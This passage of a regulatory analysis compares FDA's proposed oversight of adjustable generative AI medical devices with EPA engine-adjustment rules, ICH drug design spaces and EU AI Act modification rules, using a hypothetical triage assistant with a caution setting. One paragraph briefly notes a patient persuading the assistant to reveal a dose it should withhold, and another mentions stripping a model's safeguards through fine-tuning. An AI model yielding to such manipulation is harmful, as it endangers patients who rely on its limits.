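Device developers often don't control one part of the configuration, the foundation model. Many generative devices will depend on a model from another company, which may update it. An update could change what every setting does, as happened when Anthropic recalibrated its effort levels. FDA asks which contracts and technical controls would let device developers detect and respond to such updates.

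It also proposes a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File. A model's developer would give FDA confidential information about the model, and device developers could cite that information in their own applications with the model developer's permission. According to Innolitics, the information FDA lists for the file includes the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, how it fails in health care, its results for subgroups, its guardrails, and commitments to announce updates. In MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared the idea to drug regulation, where the maker of a gel capsule may not want to share its recipe with the drug company using it, but FDA still needs to know the recipe.

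Filing would not authorize the model for any use in a device (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and each device developer would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. FDA recognizes that model developers have little incentive to disclose this information. For adjustable devices, the commitments to announce updates would probably be the most valuable item. Measurements of how the model's own settings, such as reasoning effort, change its behavior would also help, but Innolitics doesn't list them.

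### The public comments

FDA took comments until October 19, 2026, and received more than 500, which gave conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device manufacturers and model developers, supports a grid with these two axes. But it objects that the line between informing and directing isn't self-evident, so two manufacturers could place similar devices differently. It asks for objective criteria with worked examples, and it doesn't want a function to count as riskier merely because patients use it.

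The Chamber also warns against sharp category lines. If a small difference in how a developer describes a device leads to a much heavier burden, developers will design around the line instead of the risk. That concern applies to dials, where a line could separate a setting of 0.49 from one of 0.51. But objective criteria tend to create lines, so FDA would find it hard to fully satisfy both requests.

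The Chamber rejects testing for general "competency", which it thinks implies human-like ability. It prefers tests of specific tasks that identify where a system performs reliably and where it doesn't. Such tests are probably a better basis for certifying a range of settings, because a developer can measure performance on a named task at each setting, while a general finding of competence would hide failures that occur only at some settings.

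Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that clinicians' groups want technology companies, not doctors, to answer for the safety and performance of generative devices. The groups argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The argument is strong for the model and the default settings, since a small practice can't run ten sets of benchmarks. It is weaker for a setting that a hospital chose to suit its own staffing and patients, which it knows better than the developer does. Making developers responsible for every setting would also give them a reason to offer fewer settings. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should supply products that keep working well, and that health care institutions should vet them and use them responsibly.

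Lawyers disagree about how much of this FDA may do. Some question its authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. Lenz, a device regulation expert, thinks the proposals for evaluation before approval fit existing processes, while those for monitoring afterward may need new powers. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reported a similar disagreement over an earlier request for comments, in which the device industry group AdvaMed considered FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its pathways.

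## Rules that require compliance at every setting

FDA has not yet said whether evaluating a device "as configured" means evaluating every setting hospitals can choose. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has answered the equivalent question for engines, which mechanics can retune after factory testing. An engine must meet its emission standards at every setting people can practically reach. Drug regulators also approve ranges, letting a company adjust its manufacturing process without a filing as long as it stays within limits it has shown to be safe.

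### What counts as adjustable on an engine

Section 1068.50 of eCFR's *General Compliance Provisions for Highway, Stationary, and Nonroad Programs* (2008) makes compliance at "any setting in the practically adjustable range" a condition of certifying an engine. A diesel generator, for example, might have a screw that controls when fuel enters the cylinders. Earlier injection usually saves fuel but produces more nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. If the standards applied only at the factory position, a manufacturer could certify an engine at a clean setting knowing that owners would turn the screw. Under the rule, the engine must comply at every position the screw can reach, or the manufacturer must add a stop to limit how far it turns.

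The manufacturer first identifies the engine's operating parameters, meaning features whose design lets someone adjust them to affect performance. These include the injection screw but not the bolts that hold the engine together, although a mechanic can loosen them. An operating parameter counts as adjustable if anyone can practically change it by hand, through software or by refilling a fluid. EPA makes an exception if every adjustment that affects emissions also makes the engine run badly enough for operators to notice.

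For physical parts, EPA defines "practically" with limits on time and money.

| Engine power | Who makes the adjustment | Tools | Time | Cost of parts (2020 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 kW | A typical user | Ordinary tools | 15 minutes | $30 |
| 30 to 560 kW | A qualified mechanic | Ordinary tools, including any hand tool sold in shops or online | 60 minutes | $60 |
| Above 560 kW | A qualified mechanic | Any available tools | 60 minutes | No limit |

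These limits exclude labor, tools and the time spent buying parts. A parameter doesn't count as adjustable if changing it requires extraordinary measures, such as removing a cylinder head or drilling through a plug. For example, if a lawnmower owner can reach a screw with a screwdriver in ten minutes, the setting it controls is adjustable, unless the screw is sealed behind a plug that the owner would have to drill out. Making a special tool to defeat a seal is also an extraordinary measure, but buying one from a shop is not. A parameter can therefore become adjustable when shops start selling such a tool, even if the engine hasn't changed.

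A programmable setting counts as practically adjustable if an experienced mechanic can change it with any available tool, including a device that alters computer code, no matter how long the change takes or how much it costs. The manufacturer can exclude settings from the adjustable range by locking the engine's control computer with a password or encryption, but it must also have adequate protections against people sharing and using the passwords or keys.

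If an owner can choose between operating modes, such as economy and power, the engine has to comply in each mode. A manufacturer that sells outside mechanics software for reprogramming the engine has to count every setting the software allows. EPA also treats all programmable parameters that users can't select as one collective parameter. This seems meant to stop a manufacturer from assessing fuel injection and exhaust recirculation separately and ignoring what happens when a mechanic changes both.

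### Unlikely settings and surprise tests

Many diesel engines inject a urea solution called diesel exhaust fluid to remove nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. The tank can be anywhere from full to empty, and when it is empty the nitrogen oxides go untreated. EPA can exclude part of this range from the standards if engines are sufficiently unlikely to operate there. This exclusion is available only for things that owners use up and replenish, such as exhaust fluid or the charge in a hybrid battery. It does not cover screw positions or software modes, however rarely anyone uses them.

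Under the vehicle regulation reproduced in compliance publisher J. J. Keller's *Other requirements*, EPA may also require a vehicle's adjustable parameters to be set anywhere in the practically adjustable range during any testing. The manufacturer must keep the vehicle safe throughout that range, allowing for small variations in production. For production-line marine engines, eCFR's *Preparing and testing production-line engines* lets EPA consider how a setting affects emissions and how likely anyone is to use it. Testers may therefore pay less attention to a rarely used setting, but the manufacturer can't count on that.

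EPA relies partly on the manufacturer's instructions to decide what people are likely to adjust. If the published maintenance instructions describe a routine adjustment, or dealers offer a specialized tool for it, eCFR directs the agency to conclude that people are likely to make it. EPA may inspect engines at any time and may buy them to check whether mechanics can get past the stops. If it finds that owners can adjust something the manufacturer described as fixed, it can require a new parameter or a corrected range when the manufacturer certifies engines for later model years. It can also require the manufacturer to treat the overlooked parameter as a defect.

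An engine set outside its declared range when it leaves the factory is not in its certified configuration. A certificate covers only the configurations described in the application, so selling that engine is legally the same as selling an uncertified one. The maximum civil penalty was $44,539 per engine in 2016, before later adjustments for inflation. Shipping an engine with an empty fluid tank is not a violation.

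A separate prohibition on tampering applies after the sale. An owner who knowingly disables a stop or another emission control could face a penalty of up to $4,454 per engine at 2016 levels, a tenth of the maximum for a manufacturer or dealer.

### The rule in 2026

Section 1068.50 applies from model year 2027, and manufacturers could choose to follow it earlier. Production for a model year can begin on January 2 of the preceding calendar year, so the rule may already cover engines built since January 2026. The principle predates this section, as EPA (2011) sought comments on draft guidance about an earlier adjustable-parameter regulation. EPA adopted the current section in December 2022, along with stricter standards for heavy-duty engines.

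EPA had not amended section 1068.50 by June 16, 2026. Its *Proposed Rule* (2026), published in July, would change several other parts of the engine regulations but does not list part 1068. Engines may now lose power, or trucks may slow down, when exhaust fluid runs low. These restrictions, known as inducements, are among the methods the section recognizes for making sure owners refill a tank. The proposal would replace them with warning lights or sounds on new engines. *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (Clark, 2026) reported on November 16 that the agency was still reviewing the changes.

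EPA has also used guidance to change how limits work on engines already in use. EPA (2026) applies the adjustable-parameter provisions for nonroad diesel engines to the quality of diesel exhaust fluid, because an owner can fill the tank with something else. It allows software updates that replace or supplement the existing systems for checking the fluid, and says installing them is not tampering.

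Limits like these do little if nobody checks whether engines stay within them. Meisenbach, Fleming and colleagues (2026) see the July proposal as part of a pattern in which EPA puts less emphasis on whether engines comply once they are in use (*EPA Proposes to Revise Biden-era Heavy Duty Truck Rules*). A manufacturer would still have to certify the whole range of settings, but owners who went beyond it might be less likely to be noticed.

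### Design space in drug manufacturing

Drug companies adjust their processes to cope with new equipment, different batches of raw material and changes in demand. Guideline Q8(R2) on drug development, from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and industry, allows for this through a "design space". This is the set of combinations of materials and process settings that a company has shown will produce a drug of the required quality. The company proposes the space, and regulators assess and approve it. Moving within the space does not count as a change, but leaving it normally requires the company to go through the regulatory process for changes.

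Suppose a company heats a starting material, which turns into the drug. If the heating goes on too long, the drug begins to break down into an impurity. Let T be the temperature in degrees Celsius and t the time in hours, and suppose that experiments support these formulas:

starting material left over (%) = 100 × exp(−t × 2^((T−60)/10))

impurity (%) = 0.1 × t × 3^((T−60)/10)

Each must be at most 1%. Raising the temperature by 10 degrees doubles the speed of the wanted reaction but triples the speed of the unwanted one. The first limit sets the shortest time at each temperature, and the second sets the longest. The table rounds the shortest times up and the longest times down to stay within both limits.

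| Temperature | Shortest time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 °C | 9.3 hours | 30 hours |
| 60 °C | 4.7 hours | 10 hours |
| 65 °C | 3.3 hours | 5.7 hours |
| 70 °C | 2.4 hours | 3.3 hours |
| 80 °C | No time works | No time works |

If the company now runs the reaction at 60 °C for 6 hours, the batch contains 0.25% leftover material and 0.6% impurity. It could switch to 70 °C for 3 hours without a regulatory filing, because the leftover material would stay at 0.25% and the impurity would be 0.9%. But 70 °C for 6 hours would not be acceptable, because the impurity would reach 1.8%, even though that temperature and that time are each allowed in other combinations.

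A company that prefers simple instructions could approve a rectangle inside the space, such as 60 to 65 °C for 4.7 to 5.7 hours. Checking two corners is enough, because the most starting material remains at the coolest, shortest corner (0.91%) and the most impurity forms at the hottest, longest one (0.99%). No rectangle could cover 50 to 70 °C, because the shortest acceptable time at 50 °C is longer than the longest acceptable time at 70 °C. For the same reason, ranges found by varying only one parameter at a time do not qualify as a design space under Q8(R2).

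### Established conditions and change protocols

A later ICH guideline covers changes after a drug is on the market. FDA published it in the United States as the nonbinding *Q12 Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management* (2021). It divides an application into established conditions, which are the elements necessary to assure quality, and supportive information. A company has to report changes to established conditions but can change supportive information without telling the regulator.

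In the example, the boundary of allowed temperatures and times would be an established condition, while the account of how chemists discovered the reaction would be supportive. The company can propose how to report each possible change based on how risky the change is. Extending the space to 75 °C might need approval in advance, while a less risky change might need only a notification before or after the company makes it. Changes that need no report still go into the company's quality records, which inspectors may check.

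Q12 also allows a change management protocol, which US drug regulations call a comparability protocol. A company that expects to move to a larger reactor next year can agree with the regulator now on the tests, the acceptance criteria and the type of submission it will make afterward. This resembles a PCCP, except that the company normally still reports the results to the regulator, often through a quicker procedure than the change would otherwise need.

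### The caution dial under the engine rule

If the engine rule applied to the hospital assistant, the caution dial would count as an adjustable parameter, because hospitals can move it and it changes the answers. A system prompt that hospitals can edit would count too. The 15-minute and 60-minute limits would not matter, because the assistant is software and a programmable setting counts however long it takes to change.

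In most cases, certification would depend on whether the developer can lock the setting within fixed limits. If the developer hosts the assistant and its servers reject any value outside 0.2 to 0.8, those limits define the practically adjustable range, and the developer has to show that the assistant meets its requirements at every setting in that range. If the developer publishes the weights, the range has no clear limits, so the developer could hardly certify the assistant.

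A regulator could soften this with a cost test like the one for physical parts, counting fine-tuning as adjustable only if an experienced engineer could do it in a day for $500. EPA adjusts its thresholds only for inflation, but this figure would need regular review because $500 pays for more retraining as computing gets cheaper.

The exception for adjustments that operators notice would probably not cover activation steering. A hospital would notice strings of punctuation, but it might well miss the kind of loss in arithmetic that Raj measured.

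Under the clause on selectable modes, the developer would have to certify every caution setting and reasoning effort level it offers hospitals. This matches the reading of FDA's "as configured" that covers every available setting. The clause on reprogramming software would apply to a developer that sold hospitals a fine-tuning service, since every model the hospitals could make with it would fall within the range that must comply. The developer could keep that range manageable by offering only blends of two fixed models.

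A regulator following EPA's approach to engines would assume that some customers follow a developer's published advice, such as OpenAI's prompt for leaving out unsolicited warnings. A developer that gave hospitals a similar prompt would have to test its assistant with it.

A cautious setting depends on nurses' time, which can run out just as a fluid tank can. A regulator could exclude queues longer than 12 hours from the requirement if hospitals almost never had them, and require the software to warn staff as a queue grew. The developer couldn't use the same allowance to skip settings from 0 to 0.2 by arguing that no hospital would choose them. It would have to block those settings or make the assistant comply at them.

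The power to choose the test setting is easy to apply to AI systems. If a certifier might pick 0.37, the developer has a reason to make the assistant work at every setting, not only at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The power to revise the range is harder to apply. If nurses got around the lower limit by adding "answer directly" to the prompt, a regulator following EPA's approach would correct the range in a later model year. AI systems have no model years, so the regulator would have to tie the review to new versions or to a fixed date.

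An assistant delivered with its caution set to 0.9 would be outside its certificate from the start, even if the hospital lowered the setting to 0.5 the same afternoon. The rule also helps assign responsibility when a hospital chooses 0.1 but the certified range starts at 0.2. If staff could select 0.1 from the ordinary menu, that setting was within the practically adjustable range, and the developer should have certified or blocked it. If they had to break a working lock, the hospital tampered with the system. Responsibility therefore depends on how well the developer built the limit, which an inspector can test.

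EPA's confidentiality rules would also be useful. According to the eCFR, manufacturers can't keep the emission test results in their applications secret once an engine is on sale, though they may be able to protect detailed descriptions of how the controls work. An AI developer under the same rules would have to disclose its failure rates at each tested setting but might keep its steering vector private.

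### The caution dial as a design space

The engine rule is better suited to a dial that customers move, and a design space to several settings that affect one another. Suppose the assistant meets its requirements from 0.2 to 0.8 at high reasoning effort, but only from 0.4 to 0.7 at low effort. A hospital running at 0.3 and high effort would leave the approved space if it switched to low effort to save money, just as the drug company did when it raised the temperature without shortening the time. The developer could prevent this by making the software block the combination.

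| Drug manufacturing | Hospital assistant |
|---|---|
| Design space | Approved combinations of caution and reasoning effort |
| Movement within the space | A hospital changes from 0.5 to 0.7 without a filing, and the software records it |
| Established conditions | The limits on each setting, the model version, the fixed part of the system prompt |
| Supportive information | Notes on early designs that the developer abandoned |
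| Change protocol | Agreed tests for extending the upper limit from 0.8 to 0.9, with the results reported afterward |

Q12 also covers ingredients from other companies. When a drug application refers to a supplier's confidential master file, the supplier must tell the drug company about relevant changes so the company can assess the effect on its product and report to the regulator if necessary. FDA's proposed master file for foundation models would depend on similar notices.

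A design space is safer for drug manufacturing than it would be for the assistant, for two reasons. First, the company that changes the settings also did the experiments, and it runs the process under its own quality system. A hospital doesn't have the developer's data and usually has no one trained to interpret them. Second, drug companies must confirm that each batch meets its specification before releasing it. If the formula for the impurity were slightly wrong near 70 °C, those checks could catch the bad batch before a patient took the drug, whereas the assistant's answers go straight to patients.

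### Where the comparison fails

Emissions are a physical quantity, and the standard can be a single number, such as the engine regulations' example of 0.01 grams per kilowatt-hour. Technicians measure emissions while the engine runs through a prescribed cycle of speeds and loads, so two laboratories testing the same engine at the same setting should get similar results.

Nobody has an equivalent cycle for messages from patients. Suppose the assistant misses 1% of strokes that patients describe in plain terms and 8% of those they describe in slang. If one message in ten uses slang, its failure rate is 1.7%. If half of them do, the rate is 4.5%. With a limit of 2%, the assistant would pass the first test and fail the second at the same caution setting. A regulator could prescribe a mix of messages, but hospitals have different patients, and the test would not include new slang.

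Chemists and engineers can also predict much of what happens between the settings they test. The two formulas for the reaction give the result at 63 °C even if nobody has tried it, and they show which corners of the rectangle are worst. An engine manufacturer can use engineering judgment to pick the settings most likely to fail. Developers of language models have no such formula, and the measured curves differ from one model to the next, so they would have to find most of these settings by testing.

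A password can also secure an engine better than it can secure a language model. It keeps a mechanic out of the control computer, and the driver has no other way to change the injection settings. Patients, however, can change the assistant's behavior through the messages it is meant to answer. If a patient persuades the assistant to name a dose it should have withheld, it behaves as though someone had changed its setting, even though the password protection still works. An engine-style rule would need to separately require that the assistant resist such messages at every setting.

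The harms also add up differently. Pollution from many engines mixes in the air, so regulators can reasonably care about the total, whereas good results at one hospital don't make up for a stroke missed at another. Some engine standards apply to a manufacturer's fleet on average, and manufacturers can offset dirtier engines with credits from cleaner ones. The July proposal would also let makers of medium and heavy heavy-duty engines pay penalties for engines that don't conform to the standards.

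The hardest difference concerns the requirements themselves. Engine limits are contested before EPA adopts them. In its fact sheet on the July proposal, EPA defends its changes by citing $12 billion in savings and says they retain nearly 90% of the reductions in nitrogen oxides. But once a limit is in force, every manufacturer has to meet it, and an owner who would prefer more power can't choose a different one.

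A regulator could write one limit on the assistant's missed emergencies and enforce it at every setting. A limit on needless referrals would be harder to apply this way, because someone has to decide whether sending the ibuprofen question to a nurse was needless, and the transplant clinic and the physiotherapy practice have good reason to answer differently.

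## When a deployer's adjustment makes a new system in European law

EPA holds an engine manufacturer responsible for every setting that owners can practically reach. Under the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, responsibility depends on whether the developer planned for the adjustment when it had the system assessed. If it didn't, and the adjustment affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose, the law treats the result as a new system, and whoever made the adjustment takes on the developer's duties. A hospital that made such an adjustment to a medical AI system could therefore legally become its developer.

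### Which systems the rules cover, and from when

These rules apply to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs outside assessment under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act. It is also high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement, though the Act exempts some of these systems if they pose no significant risk. The hospital assistant would probably qualify under Annex I, because software that informs treatment decisions usually needs outside assessment under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. It might also qualify under Annex III, which includes the triage of emergency patients. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) offer practical help with classification.

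As of December 2026, the high-risk duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), took effect on July 27 and postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that the Omnibus did not suspend the duties that already applied. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives the dates for the other parts of the Act.

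| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Definitions, including that of substantial modification, and the original list of prohibited practices |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties of developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties and the procedures for conformity assessment |
| December 2, 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent; marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on sale before August 2 |
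| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems (originally August 2, 2026) |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I systems (originally August 2, 2027) |

The rule that a substantially modified system needs a new assessment has formally applied since August 2026. But the requirements for that assessment, and the rules that shift responsibility to a deployer, start in December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, no hospital can become the developer of a high-risk system under the AI Act, although device law may already give it a similar role.

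Under a grace period, if at least one unit of a system is lawfully on sale before the high-risk duties start, the developer can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030. Adjusting a setting that was always part of the design probably isn't a significant change, but replacing the underlying model might be.

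### What counts as a substantial modification

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) sets out the Article 3(23) definition of a substantial modification. Schnurr wrote the paper for the think tank CERRE, whose members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the project. A substantial modification is a change to a system already on the market or in use that the developer didn't foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the requirements. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements, which cover matters such as accuracy, robustness, human oversight and data quality, or modify the intended purpose that the assessment covered.

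*Article 43*, on the European Commission's website, requires a new conformity assessment for a substantially modified system even if the same deployer keeps using it. For most Annex III systems, developers carry out the assessment themselves. Medical devices instead follow the procedure in device law, which usually involves a notified body, an independent organization that a national authority designates to assess products.

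Under Article 43(4), when high-risk systems "continue to learn" after they go on sale, changes to the systems and their performance don't count as substantial if the developer determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128* describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

The caution dial doesn't fit that description, because the assistant is locked and a person moves the dial. But the definition of substantial modification excludes every change that the developer planned in the assessment, whether or not the system learns. A developer can therefore cover the dial in the assessment by naming its range, testing it and documenting the results. The definition doesn't require the developer to make the planned changes itself, so this route suits a dial better than FDA's change control plans do.

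It is less clear how much compliance has to change. Suppose the assistant is allowed to miss at most 2% of emergencies, and an unplanned change raises its miss rate from 1.0% to 1.4%. The assistant still meets the limit, so on a strict reading of the definition the change has not affected compliance. The recital is broader and covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system.

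The Commission's *Blue Guide*, a nonbinding handbook on EU product law, points toward the broader reading. As Schnurr summarizes its test, a change is substantial if it takes a product outside its original risk assessment, either creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, and calls for new protective measures. The guide doesn't require anyone to repeat tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect.

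### Moving the dial within the documented range

Suppose the developer had the dial assessed from 0.2 to 0.8 and states that range in the instructions for use. A hospital that moves the dial from 0.5 to 0.7 has made a planned change. The developer is still responsible for the assistant's compliance at 0.7, and the hospital is still a deployer.

*Article 26*, on the European Commission's website, sets out the hospital's own duties. The hospital must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the assistant, monitor how it works and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the assistant may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must promptly tell the developer and the authorities and stop using the assistant.

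It is unclear whether adjusting a setting makes a new system if the developer supplied the setting without having its whole range assessed. Schnurr describes a retailer that uses the vendor's configuration interface to change how a hiring system weights its scores and to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The retailer doesn't change the code or the training data, but the system's risks may change. Schnurr doesn't say whether this is a substantial modification and asks for official guidance.

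Under the engine rule, the vendor would have to make the system comply at every cut-off its interface allows. Under the AI Act, the retailer could argue that a vendor foresees the use of its own interface. But the definition refers to what the developer foresaw or planned in the conformity assessment, so a control that the assessment did not cover may not qualify. A hospital should therefore get the assessed range in writing instead of relying on the range the interface allows.

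Schnurr also points out that the developer decides how broad the initial assessment is, and so who bears the burden of reassessment later. A developer that has only the 0.5 setting assessed saves money on testing, but each hospital that needs another setting may then have to arrange its own assessment.

### Moving the dial beyond the range

A hospital that chooses 0.1 breaches the instructions for use, regardless of the effect on patients. If the assistant then misses 4% of emergencies, above the 2% limit, the hospital has also made a substantial modification. *Article 25*, on the European Commission's website, makes such a deployer the provider, the Act's term for the developer. The hospital would then need a conformity assessment, technical documentation and a quality management system, which few hospitals could produce for a language model.

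The original developer stops being the provider of "that specific AI system", which presumably means this hospital's installation and not every copy. It must still cooperate with the new provider. The Omnibus specifies that this includes, where relevant, supplying technical documentation, describing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. Under the Omnibus, developers that fail to cooperate can also be fined. A developer is exempt from the duty if it clearly specifies that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. That exemption may cover the maker of a general chatbot, but probably not the maker of the assistant, because the assistant is already high-risk.

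At 0.19, the assistant may behave almost exactly as it does at 0.2. The hospital would still be breaching the instructions, but it would not become the provider if the change did not affect compliance. It could only find that out by testing, and it lacks the developer's test cases and staff. Article 25 doesn't cover a hospital that moves the dial back the same afternoon. Read literally, the hospital became the provider when it made the change, and nothing in the article returns that role to the developer.

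The developer may share the blame, because its risk management has to cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a hospital picking 0.1 from an ordinary menu is easy to foresee. Locking the setting at 0.2 would protect both the developer and the hospital.

### Giving the assistant a new purpose with a prompt

Suppose a developer has an assistant assessed only for answering routine questions and referring the rest. A hospital then adds a sentence to the system prompt telling the assistant to recommend doses of blood thinners. This changes the assistant's intended purpose, which is a substantial modification even if every dose is correct. Under Article 25, the hospital becomes the provider and needs a new assessment.

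A prompt can also turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and writes a prompt template that makes it rank job applicants by their CVs. The chat system was not high-risk, but the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system by giving it a high-risk purpose. The same would happen to a hospital that prompted a general chatbot to triage emergency patients.

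These examples are fairly clear because someone decided on the new purpose and wrote it down. Schnurr also considers a company that gives all its employees a general assistant. Human resources staff start using it to summarize CVs and then to compare candidates, though they still do the ranking themselves. In a hospital, nurses might ask an office assistant to summarize patients' messages before deciding whom to call first. Neither organization chose a high-risk use, and the Act has no clear threshold for when such help becomes high-risk.

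It is also uncertain whether expanding a system's existing purpose counts as changing it. Schnurr asks whether a hiring system assessed for entry-level retail jobs changes its purpose when the company uses it for every job it advertises. A hospital would face the same question if it extended the assistant from its orthopedic clinic to its cancer ward. The assistant would still answer patients' messages, but they would involve different drugs and emergencies.

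### Fine-tuning the assistant

Fine-tuning on a hospital's own messages is the adjustment most likely to affect compliance without anyone noticing. The assistant might learn the local names for clinics but become worse at recognizing strokes in patients who write in a second language. If fine-tuning affects compliance and the developer didn't plan for it, the hospital becomes the provider.

The allowance for systems that continue to learn probably doesn't help, because the hospital is deliberately retraining the assistant, which isn't adapting automatically. The developer could still plan for fine-tuning in the initial assessment, with limits on the training and a fixed test for every version. But the more freedom hospitals had to choose training examples, the harder it would be for the developer to show that it had assessed the result in advance.

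It is unclear whether even routine retraining creates a new system. Schnurr describes an employer that regularly retrains its hiring system on the last twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but accuracy may shift slightly between demographic groups. Schnurr would like the guidelines to specify whether this counts as a new system.

With a hosted service, the hospital might choose the examples while the developer's servers do the training, so both would have helped to make the modification. Article 25 shifts responsibility to a third party that makes a substantial modification, but it doesn't explain how to divide responsibility for a joint one. A contract could settle who pays for the assessment, but not necessarily who the provider is.

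### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

Fine-tuning the assistant also changes the language model inside it. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, such as documenting the model and informing companies that build on it. On July 18, 2025, the Commission published guidelines that cover who has these duties after someone modifies a model. According to Schnurr, whoever modifies a model may become the provider of the new model if the change significantly alters its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

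The guidelines use compute, the number of calculations done in training, as an indicative criterion. A modifier becomes the provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

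A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. A model with 30 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would have taken about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold would be 6 × 10²³. Fine-tuning it on a hospital's 20,000 messages of 500 tokens each, in three passes, uses about 5.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. The hospital could do 100,000 times as much fine-tuning and still be below the threshold.

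Compute is a useful measure because a company can estimate it before training starts, and the result doesn't depend on which behavior someone decides to test. The threshold also spares small firms the paperwork required of model developers, and large gains in capability have often required a lot of training.

Compute is a poor measure of changes in behavior. In Hoscilowicz's test, a short text in the prompt greatly changed the model's behavior without any training. According to Schnurr's paper, numerical thresholds could help in the rules for high-risk systems but shouldn't favor one technology over another. A compute threshold does favor some technologies, because it counts fine-tuning and ignores prompts.

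This weakness matters less for the assistant than it seems to, because the rules for high-risk systems have no compute threshold. A hospital whose fine-tuning makes the assistant exceed its limit on missed emergencies becomes the provider of the system, even if it used far less compute than the threshold for becoming the provider of the model. The gap is more serious for powerful models outside high-risk systems. Someone could remove such a model's safeguards and raise its systemic risk with a tiny fraction of the threshold compute. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat that person as the model's provider, but the person could not predict this from the amount of compute used.

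### The overlap with medical device law

If the assistant is a medical device, the developer follows the conformity assessment in device law, which then also covers the AI Act's requirements. The Omnibus confirms that this also holds for a device whose purpose appears in Annex III. Notified bodies for medical devices can assess the AI requirements if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028.

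Article 16 of the Medical Device Regulation already places the manufacturer's obligations on anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device on the market or modifies it in a way that may affect compliance. If, in December 2026, a hospital told the assistant to recommend doses, it could therefore take on a manufacturer's duties a year or more before the AI Act's equivalent rule applies.

The two laws also use different tests for changes. Schnurr recommends that the AI Act follow the model of guidance on significant software changes from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together national device regulators. The guidance includes a flowchart and examples of both significant and non-significant changes. But it covers devices that still rely on certificates under older EU law, so a developer can't assume that a change that counts as minor under the guidance would also be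 minor under the AI Act.

The main official guidance on the overlap is MDCG 2025-6, a set of questions and answers that the same group and the EU's AI Board published in June 2025. It treats the two laws as complementary and lets manufacturers combine the technical documentation for both. It was published before the Omnibus, so the dates it gives for high-risk devices are no longer correct.

More changes are due before the duties begin. By August 1, 2027, the Commission must publish guidelines on complying with both the AI Act and product laws without duplicating work. By August 2, it must specify where AI Act duties can be limited because product law already protects people at least as well. It may limit Article 25, which can turn a hospital into a provider, but not Article 26, which requires the hospital to follow the instructions. For medical devices, the Article 25 rule could therefore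 be narrower by the time it takes effect.

### Too broad or too narrow

Schnurr's main worry is that regulators will read the rules too broadly. Developers update AI systems constantly, and if too many updates count as substantial, developers and deployers may forgo improvements to avoid a new assessment. A low threshold for a change of purpose could also turn many ordinary users of general-purpose systems into providers. Raposo objects more generally in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only postponed the problem.

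The objection is reasonable for dials. A cancer clinic might find that its patients are safer at 0.85 than at 0.8, and then have to choose between keeping a setting it believes is worse and risking becoming a provider. The best remedy is probably to assess a wider range, since a looser definition would also exempt the hospital that wants 0.1.

The opposite concern is that harmful changes can escape the rules. Schnurr's paper also notes that a series of small updates may add up to a large change even if none is substantial alone. Schnurr suggests that the Commission's AI Office consider periodic reassessment of the accumulated changes, weighed against the extra cost. FDA's comparison of each new version with the original device serves much the same purpose.

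Connected systems are harder to deal with. In another of Schnurr's examples, one hospital system scores patients' risk before surgery, and a second, which monitors them on the ward afterward, uses those scores to set its alarm threshold, with tighter limits for high-risk patients. The first system's developer releases a planned update that improves accuracy for elderly patients. Some scores change, so the second system's thresholds change too, and its alarms may become less reliable. The update has in effect adjusted another company's product, yet there may be no substantial modification of either system. According to Schnurr, the Act also doesn't appear to require a third party that modifies a system to tell the original developer, so developers may not hear about changes that matter to them.

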